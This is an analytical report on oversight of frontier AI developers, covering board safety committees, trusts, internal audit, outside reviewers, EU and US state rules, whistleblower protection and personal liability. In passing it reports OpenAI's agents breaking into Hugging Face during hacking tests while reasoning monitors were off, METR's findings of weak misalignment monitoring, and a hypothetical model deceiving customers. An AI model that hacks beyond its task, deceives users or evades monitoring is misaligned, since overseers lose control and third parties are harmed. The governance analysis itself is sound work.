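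Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that he sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings and see the information its directors receive about safety decisions. The committee then had four members. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left it in 2024, which made it look more independent.

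Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped a release. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models many other times. He recalled no pushback from the company.

This is good evidence that the committee has used its power. The informal delays also suggest that a launch normally waits for the committee's review, so that a question from the committee can be enough to postpone it. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

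Not For Private Gain's main complaint about the committee's independence is that the foundation's and company's boards overlap. A director who sits on both may approve a plan at the company and then have to judge it for the foundation. When the group wrote its September 2026 report, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to have a second foundation-only director by late October 2026. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

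In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer at the company, so he appears to be the required second foundation-only director, although the announcement does not mention that requirement. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later tested advanced models for the US government, so few directors could question a safety researcher as closely. He remains in government as a senior adviser but will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

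In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three, but stressed that these were rough personal beliefs. He did not think OpenAI or its rivals were on track to make the risk acceptable. He wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

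One expert can't read everything a large developer produces. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although it has hired people to give out grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Calvin also signed the 2026 report, so the two criticisms are not independent. OpenAI has agreed to supply the foundation with staff and resources but has not published the agreement, so the committee may have help that outsiders can't see.

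OpenAI also has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. A public launch clearly counts, but restarting an internal test after an intrusion may not, although the Hugging Face incident showed how important that decision can be. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

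The committee's access to safety staff came into question in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. All three say they stayed within the company's norms. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee and two of the company's advisory bodies, they warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable.

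The letter gives one side of a dispute, and it doesn't show that safety staff couldn't reach the directors, since Balesni had discussed his work with board members. Whoever is right, an employee who has watched colleagues lose their jobs over what they shared may hesitate to share anything with the committee. OpenAI could reduce that fear with a written rule that any employee may contact the committee without telling a manager, and that doing so never counts as mishandling information.

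### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a less direct outside check on its models. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors. Under the design Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees would own no shares in the company and would choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board.

Anthropic's trust can't approve or delay a launch or stop a training run. If the trustees thought a model due out on Friday was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors, who could instruct or replace the chief executive. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had chosen, but probably not by Friday. The trustees have more influence over slower decisions. For example, the board has to approve changes to the company's safety policy, and directors the trustees chose may examine a proposal to weaken it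 more carefully.

OpenAI's committee can act on a single model, but most of its members have also helped direct the company that wants to release it. Anthropic's trustees have less reason to favour a launch, but they also have much less power than the committee to prevent it. A developer could address both problems by letting trustees with no financial interest appoint a majority of a safety committee that can delay launches. It might struggle to find suitable people for these roles. Christiano, for example, was one of the Anthropic trust's first trustees before he worked for the government and then joined OpenAI's board.

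Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That matters more now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, as *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* noted in October (Mowshowitz, 2026). New shareholders may care less about the trust's purpose than the founders and early investors did.

### Internal audit, step by step

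Directors and trustees work part-time, so they need someone inside the company who reports to them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed giving this job to internal audit. A chief risk officer tells the directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that estimate. Schuett found no public sign that any leading developer had an internal audit team.

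*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out many of the practical details. The first step is to choose a head of internal audit. Under the profession's international standards, the board authorises that person's appointment and removal. Evidence from banks and Boeing suggests that the board should also set their pay.

The head then lists the company's main risks and traces how each could lead to harm. To prevent criminals from using a model for a major cyberattack, for instance, the company has to recognise the model's hacking ability, block dangerous answers, notice misuse after release and respond quickly. Whoever approves the launch also has to take the risk into account. The auditors can examine each of these steps. The head proposes a plan for the next 12 months, focused on the largest risks that remain after existing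 safeguards, and the board approves it. In Gomez and colleagues' illustration, the auditors spend 100 days on the tests for hacking ability and 80 on the company's response to incidents.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or the way people make decisions. Checking the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce experts, and the results go out of date quickly as the model and the attacks on it change. Checking the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, needs skills that IT auditors already have. Checking how people make decisions is cheapest, and its findings stay valid longest, but the paperwork can look excellent while the safeguards fail, as Gomez and colleagues illustrate with Equifax.

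Schuett suggests that auditors could ask which dangerous abilities nobody tested for, and sit in on discussions of test results to challenge convenient interpretations. They could also check whether a company is keeping its promise to pause when its safeguards are inadequate. Because a pause is expensive, the people involved have a strong reason to decide that the safeguards are good enough.

A company can employ all its auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Outsiders look more independent, but they know less about the company and may have to take secrets off its premises. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists when needed. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. The British digital bank Monzo used only outside auditors in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

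Secrecy is the hardest practical problem because a stolen model could do great harm. Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors need into four kinds.

| Information | Examples | Danger if it leaks | What auditors can't do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Low | Work out who is accountable |
| Procedural | Testing methods, system documents | Moderate | Judge whether a safeguard's design is sound |
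| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Medium to high | Tell whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | The model itself, logs, raw test results | Highest | Check the model, or most of the systems around it |

A company can let auditors see its most sensitive material in a secure room, for a limited time, while recording what they do. OpenAI set similar limits in 2025 when it let the testing organisation Apollo Research read the private reasoning of two of its models. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance, and explain what they could not check.

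Audit findings go to both management and the board. Each finding has a severity rating, a recommended fix, management's reply, a named owner and a deadline. In one of Gomez and colleagues' examples, the company has deleted records of conversations before investigators could use them, so the auditors recommend keeping records of suspicious conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days. The auditors later check that the company has made the change. Because management also sees the findings and may edit them, the board should receive the auditors' original text as well as any edited version.

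Companies usually audit their riskiest activities once a year, which can be too slow for an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual finding could be three models out of date. A shorter review of one urgent subject takes six to eight weeks. More frequent audits would help, but safety staff would have to spend more time away from their own work answering the auditors' questions.

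Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that very few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. An internal audit team could also take confidential reports from staff, so that an engineer who fears a research lead could raise a concern without sending secrets outside the company.

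### Do three lines create false comfort?

Internal audit is the third of the three lines, after the people who take a risk and the people who oversee them. The parliamentary commission that examined HBOS concluded in its final report on British banking, in June 2013, that the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security, blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability. It also found that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit had lacked the status to challenge the people bringing in the money.

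Extra checks can make oversight worse if each reviewer relies on the others. Suppose a careful reviewer who knows that nobody else will look misses 40% of serious problems. Three equally careful reviewers working independently would together miss only about 6%. But if each assumes that the others will be thorough, and so misses 75%, together they miss about 42%, slightly more than the single reviewer. Credit Suisse had two risk teams and a committee, but they did not prevent the Archegos loss.

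Schuett briefly mentions critics of the three lines model and replies by citing two scholars, Davies and Zhivitskaya, who consider it still "the most carefully articulated risk management system" yet developed. This reply is weak, since a carefully articulated system can still fail. A better reply is that the commission was describing lines with unclear owners and low status, and a company can correct both. It can make one named executive responsible for each risk and make clear that later checks do not reduce that responsibility. It can also give its auditors the rank and access to challenge that executive. Removing the second and third lines would leave the people who build a model as the only judges of whether it is safe.

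Schuett also wants internal auditors, outside auditors and other reviewers to coordinate to avoid duplicated work and gaps. This makes sense for dividing up subjects, but if the reviewers also share their evidence, one misleading document from management can mislead all of them, as with the two committees that read the same summary.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR published three reviews of Anthropic, which differed in how much METR could see and how much it could publish.

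| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October, on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings | Anthropic's internal risk report | It could veto or redact the review, and did neither | The risk was probably low, but the report was far from enough to be confident |
| November, on risks from automating AI research | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | It could redact the review | The risk from July's models was low, but they may have crossed an early-warning threshold |
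| November, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Extensive private data | It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | AI was significantly speeding up model development |

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage, less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

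The most important thing for a board to know is why METR agreed that the risk was low. If a model is safe because its abilities are limited, a more capable successor may not be. METR also found some of the most useful evidence in examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But Anthropic's staff had written the internal report too, so METR could find only the weaknesses they had recorded.

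METR had much better access for the two November reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that July's models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. An outside opinion is particularly useful when a model is near a threshold, because the developer has a reason to judge it just below if crossing would require extra work.

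The third review shows that better access can come with limits on what a reviewer may publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable aim, since a safety review should not speed up a race between developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which important evidence it had been unable to discuss, but readers have to trust its judgement on evidence they can't see.

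A company's directors don't have to accept the same limit, because they are not competitors and already have a duty to keep its secrets. A developer could therefore let the reviewer send the complete report directly to a board committee and to management at the same time, and redact only the public version.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The company set many of the terms itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September it named four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal in computer security because publishing a flaw too early helps attackers, but a company that also chooses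 the subjects can leave out those that worry it most.

The pilot that followed in November puts a six-person Apollo Research team inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's two public reports, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

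Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that assessors contacted by an employee who is not on a pre-approved list must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report something a manager would rather hide is therefore likely to stay silent.

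Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could be especially valuable because staff write them before they know what an assessor will ask. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

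The four organisations also have different jobs. METR is assessing OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run, but it can't choose to examine a different run where the problem may be. METR had also stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. This work may make the models safer without giving the public or the board much of a check on management.

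Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised. Both judgements seem fair. OpenAI let the assessors in voluntarily, which is to its credit but also means it can end the arrangement when the pilot is over. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had worried about this, and asked the company not to use their dismissal as an excuse to give outside auditors less access.

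### Scoring companies from the outside

Other reviewers score what companies publish, so they don't depend on private access. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%.

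Risk governance was one of four parts of the assessment, and covered who makes decisions, who challenges them and whether anyone audits the result. A company can describe these arrangements without revealing technical secrets, so secrecy is not a good reason to leave them out. However, the scores are based on documents, so a company with good auditors but a short framework would score badly, and one whose staff ignore a detailed framework would score well.

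The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has a wider scope. A panel of experts grades companies on their public record and their answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade of the eight companies, a C+. Seven months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The C+ suggested weaknesses, but readers could not have learned from it that OpenAI was not running its monitors of model reasoning on its hacking tests. A low grade can embarrass a company into publishing a missing policy, but the panel can't tell whether anyone follows the policy.

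### What each check could miss

Each of these checks has a different blind spot if management controls its information.

| Check | What management could control | What the check could miss | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | The briefing before a launch | Warnings from training or internal tests that never become part of a launch file | Its own staff, with direct access to the incident log |
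| Trust that elects directors | Most of what trustees hear about the company | A dangerous decision, until it is too late to change it | Regular private meetings with safety staff |
| Internal audit | The list of risks, and the people and records available | A risk that nobody put on the list | Auditors who add their own risks and choose whom to interview |
| Outside reviewers | The models, staff and dates within the agreed scope | A problem in a different team or training run | The right to choose some of the runs they examine |
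| Public scores | What the company publishes | Any gap between the documents and daily practice | Published results from auditors and outside reviewers |

Reviewers' right to choose which training runs they examine matters even when they can examine very few. Suppose a developer has 100 runs, five of which show serious misbehaviour. If managers choose ten for the reviewers to see, they can easily leave out all five. If the reviewers choose ten at random, they have about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five, and with 30 runs the chance is 84%. Managers who don't know which runs the reviewers will pick also have a reason to keep all 100 in order. The developer would have to prepare secure access to every run, including its most secret ones, and the limits on the November pilot suggest that OpenAI was not yet ready to do so.

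## Legal duties and personal liability

OpenAI can end its outside assessors' access when the pilot is over, and a developer can abolish a safety post as easily as it created one. Law can make such changes harder by requiring the company to have the post, by protecting the person who holds it, or by making that person liable for doing the job badly. A law can do one without the others. The American rule on bank chief risk officers (CROs), for example, required a post, but risk did not clearly fall at the banks that had to fill it.

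### The EU code, level by level

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. A code of practice describes one way to comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose another way, and that the European Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Most leading developers signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with responsibility.

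The chapter *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) separates four jobs and describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough.

| Job | Who does it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Oversee how the company handles the risk | A board committee or another independent body | A smaller company may give the job to one director |
| Own the risk and manage serious incidents | Executives whose work creates the risk, such as the heads of research and product | They assign parts of it to managers below them |
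| Support and monitor the owners, and carry out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a CRO | This executive must not also run research or product development |
| Assure the board that the safeguards are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar | Internal auditors, and outsiders where appropriate, support this person |

This is close to Schuett's plan for AI companies. The condition on the monitoring executive is the most demanding part. Under this arrangement, Jared Kaplan, who led both research and safety policy under Anthropic's framework of December 2025, could own the risk but could not also monitor it. Mia Glaese, who oversees both research and safety at OpenAI, could not monitor it either. Neither company necessarily breaks the code, because a signatory can organise itself differently if it can justify the result.

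The code also requires the company's top management to oversee whether the people in these jobs get enough staff, money, information and computing power. It sets no minimum, so a developer could refuse a safety team's request for more computing power and still argue that the team had enough. But the directors would at least have had to consider the question, which OpenAI's directors may never have done when its Superalignment team was asking for its promised share.

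The code mentions protection from retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture, alongside anonymous staff surveys and leaders who explain the safety framework. In this example, the company does not dismiss, demote or negatively evaluate people who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risk. The code does not give the monitoring executive a veto or specify who sets that executive's pay. If a company breaks the underlying law, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but individuals do not have to pay.

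### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk that includes their "internal governance practices". The law does not specify what those practices should be. A company could comply by giving a named executive a veto or by having a committee meet every month, as long as it did what it had written.

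The more a company promises in its framework, the more commitments it can breach, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. This may help explain why OpenAI wrote a second, narrower framework for legal purposes. The duty to follow the framework has already led to at least one dispute. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

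New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state rewrote it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The table compares SB 53 with the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | Describe the practices and follow them | The same, but described "in detail" |
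| Named staff | None | Three contacts for official inquiries, with no duty to manage risk |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who work on the most serious risks | No section of its own |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In both states the attorney general can sue the company, and neither law requires an executive to pay. New York's attorney general announced a unit in November 2026 to enforce the RAISE Act, and another state office opened registration for developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

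New York could go further without a new law. DWT says the RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, which California's agency lacks, and that the department has led on cybersecurity for almost a decade. Its cybersecurity rules make banks and insurers appoint a chief information security officer (CISO), who must report to the board at least once a year. The CISO and the most senior executive also sign an annual statement on whether the company complied. Nobody has tested whether the Act would allow a similar rule for AI developers.

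AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed successor to New York's Act would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors.

### Who may blow the whistle

SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This covers a specialist who tests models for deception, but may not cover a product engineer who comes across a message board used by AI agents. California's general law still protects employees who report that their company has broken the law. Amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from the protected group and cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according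 to a California Assembly committee analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late changes narrowed the protections.

A covered employee can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or outside assessors such as METR. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the employee every month on their response to the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. Luskin (2025) criticises the law in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights.

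The provision on proof may be the most useful. Employees who sue have to show only that their disclosure was a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. They observe that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that colleagues will draw their own conclusions. SB 53's rule on proof would help in such a dispute, but its special protection covers only breaches of SB 53 itself and dangers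 that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It probably would not cover an objection about children's use of a chatbot.

### Three federal bills

Members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require a set level of human oversight.

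The provisions Hashim and colleagues describe bind the company and leave it to decide which executive answers for the model. The SAFE AI Act could still influence that decision indirectly, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as breaking into another company's servers. That liability would give a chief executive a stronger reason to grant someone the power to stop such actions.

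Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, but a presidential order already directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### Protecting the officer: Europe's data protection officers

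The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has protected a similar officer since 2018. Public bodies, and companies whose main business involves large-scale tracking of people or large amounts of sensitive data, must appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it follows the rules and deals with the regulator.

The employer may not instruct the officer on how to do this work, so neither a marketing director nor the chief executive can order a favourable opinion on a new tracking tool. The employer also may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. It must provide the necessary resources and let the officer report directly to the highest level of management. The officer may also hold another post if the duties do not conflict.

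In February 2023, the EU's Court of Justice explained when a data protection officer has a conflict of interest. The case concerned X-FAB Dresden, a German company whose data protection officer also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The court held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties involve deciding the objectives and methods of processing personal data. National courts must assess each case individually, looking at the organisation's structure and policies. Germany's highest labour court then decided that the two posts were incompatible.

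An AI developer's officer for model behaviour would fail the test if they also decided what models the company trains and how. That would rule out a head of research, or a chief science officer who sets the research programme. A general counsel might pass, but regulators can apply such tests strictly. In 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit, roles that involved decisions about personal data.

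The protection against dismissal is limited because an employer can give another reason for the dismissal. German law closes most of this gap by requiring a serious cause to dismiss any data protection officer whose appointment is mandatory. The Court of Justice accepted that rule in 2022, provided it did not stop employers from dismissing unqualified or negligent officers.

Most of the evidence on how the data protection officer's role works comes from officers and their employers. In 2023 data protection authorities across Europe received more than 17,000 replies to questionnaires. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the authorities, reported in January 2024 that most officers said they had the skills they needed, had clear tasks and received no instructions on how to do them. It also found that some had too few resources, some had conflicting duties and some did not report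 to top management. People answering their own regulator have a reason to make their organisation look compliant, so these problems are probably more common than reported. The survey can't show whether the role made anyone's data safer.

A data protection officer can advise against a decision but cannot block it. If the company ignores the advice, it is liable and the officer is not. This makes it easier for the officer to give unwelcome advice, but it also lets executives treat the advice as one opinion among many.

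### Liability: Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain chose nearly the opposite approach for its bankers after the failures of 2008, when regulators struggled to show which executive was responsible for what. The Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016 for banks and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager needs the regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. The PRA Rulebook, from the regulator that supervises banks' soundness, covers how firms allocate responsibilities and whether managers are fit for their posts.

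If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can act against the manager only if they prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have been expected to take. An earlier plan would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped it before it took effect, after bankers warned that it would drive good people away.

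In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018, and many customers then had trouble using them. The regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure the bank checked whether its main supplier was ready. He had authority over the work but relied too easily on someone else's assurance. An executive who accepts a research team's word that a model is safe, without asking what the team tested, would be in a similar position.

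In its December 2020 evaluation of the regime, the regulator reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the rules had improved individuals' behaviour. Firms are unlikely to tell their regulator that its rules achieved nothing, and the survey had no comparison group. Regulators have fined very few people for failing in this duty, so any managers who became more careful mostly did so without seeing a colleague punished. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime to halve the burden on firms, but did not propose scrapping it.

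Some of the regime's effect may come from putting each manager's responsibilities in writing rather than from the threat of a fine. At Credit Suisse, for example, a signed list of responsibilities would have settled before Archegos defaulted which of the two division heads was in charge of the American swaps business. The regime also limits how long senior posts can stay vacant. Its original rules let a firm use an unapproved stand-in for an absent senior manager for up to 12 weeks, whereas Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for eight months.

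### Joe Sullivan at Uber

In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had copied its data, including records on about 57 million users and drivers. Ten days earlier Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, had testified to the US Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating a previous breach. Uber did not tell the commission about the new breach, and paid the hackers $100,000 through its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

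A new chief executive disclosed the breach and dismissed Sullivan a year later. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a crime. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

The jury convicted Sullivan for hiding what the hackers had done, not for failing to keep them out, and he had ample authority over how the security team handled the payment. Many security chiefs saw him as a scapegoat, and they had a point in that he had told Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, about the breach, and prosecutors did not charge Kalanick.

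### Tim Brown at SolarWinds

Tim Brown had less power. He was a vice-president in charge of security at SolarWinds, an American software company, and reported to its chief information officer. Hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in the company's software updates, which thousands of customers installed in 2020. Brown became chief information security officer afterwards.

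In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and Brown for fraud. It alleged that the company had published a reassuring statement about its security while Brown and colleagues were describing serious weaknesses in internal messages and presentations. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about what the company told investors after the attack, but allowed the fraud claim about the security statement to proceed. The commission dropped the case permanently in November 2025, but said this did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

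Brown won after two years as a defendant. The part of the case that survived longest concerned what the company told the public, not how well it protected its software. If an officer can't fix the weaknesses described in internal messages and the company still publishes a confident statement, the officer can avoid the conflict between the messages and the statement only by getting the statement corrected or refusing to support it.

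### Does liability make officers careful?

The best evidence that personal liability can make managers more cautious comes from a 2021 article in the *Journal of Finance* by Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran. They studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when managers could lose their own money if their bank failed. New state laws protected the property that wives brought into marriages made after the laws changed, so bankers who married after the change had less to lose than those who married before it. Banks run by the protected managers borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

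Wedding dates are a much better basis for comparison than the organisation charts banks choose, because few bankers can have chosen their wedding date with lending policy in mind. But these managers ran their banks, so they had the power to refuse loans when the fear of losing the family's money gave them a reason to.

An invented example shows what changes when the officer has no such power. A head of safety faces a personal penalty of $1 million if a model causes a serious incident, and the chance of one is 10%. An extra test would cut that chance to 4%, but pressing for it takes effort and goodwill that the head values at $20,000. If the head can only ask for the test, the company agrees one time in four, so asking cuts the chance of an incident by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The head can also write a memo recording their concerns, which takes almost no effort and halves their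 chance of being held liable if an incident happens.

| Expected penalty the head avoids by pursuing the test | Can order the test | Can only ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Without a memo | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| With a memo already on file | $30,000 | $7,500 |

The head who can order the test does so in either case, because the benefit exceeds $20,000. The head who can only ask for it writes the memo to guard against liability and doesn't ask, which leaves the model as dangerous as before. Once the memo is on file, even doubling the penalty would not make asking worthwhile.

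The same example also explains why posts go vacant. After writing the memo, the powerless head still faces an expected penalty of $50,000 and can do little to reduce it. A sensible candidate would want more pay or a different job. In a 2024 survey by the security company Proofpoint, about two-thirds of CISOs said they worried about personal liability, and 72% said they would not join a company that did not insure its executives against it. Survey answers about a future job are weak evidence of what people will do, and companies still fill these posts. The greater danger may be that the job goes to the people who worry least about liability.

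A memo recording an officer's objection can change a decision if it reaches the directors, and an officer who knows that investigators will read the file later has a reason to escalate the concern instead of just grumbling about it. The memo is more likely to help if the law protects officers only when they have sent their objection to someone who could act on it, because the easiest way for them to protect themselves then also informs the board.

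Britain's financial rules are meant to give the people they hold liable enough authority to do their jobs. Financial Conduct Authority guidance says that a chief risk officer (CRO) should be fully independent of the business units and have sufficient authority, stature and resources. If a firm withholds these, the regulator can criticise the firm, and the CRO has a stronger defence when asked whether they took reasonable steps. American security chiefs have nothing comparable in most industries.

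### What a head of AI safety should answer for

It is reasonable to hold a head of AI safety liable for dishonesty, whatever powers the job carries, because anyone can refuse to sign a false report. SB 53 already forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though only the company pays the penalty. Liability for dishonesty is becoming more relevant as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public, because their safety reports will also reach investors, and a report that omits a failed test could lead to the kind of claim Brown faced.

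Liability for a model's behaviour should fall on whoever had the power to prevent it. Suppose the head of research refuses to free up chips for a deception test, and the model later deceives customers in the way the test would have revealed. The head of research should have to explain the refusal. The head of safety should have to show that they asked for the chips in time, told the board about the refusal and described the risk accurately. If the head of safety were liable for the deception itself, the head of research could refuse the chips and leave someone else to take the blame.

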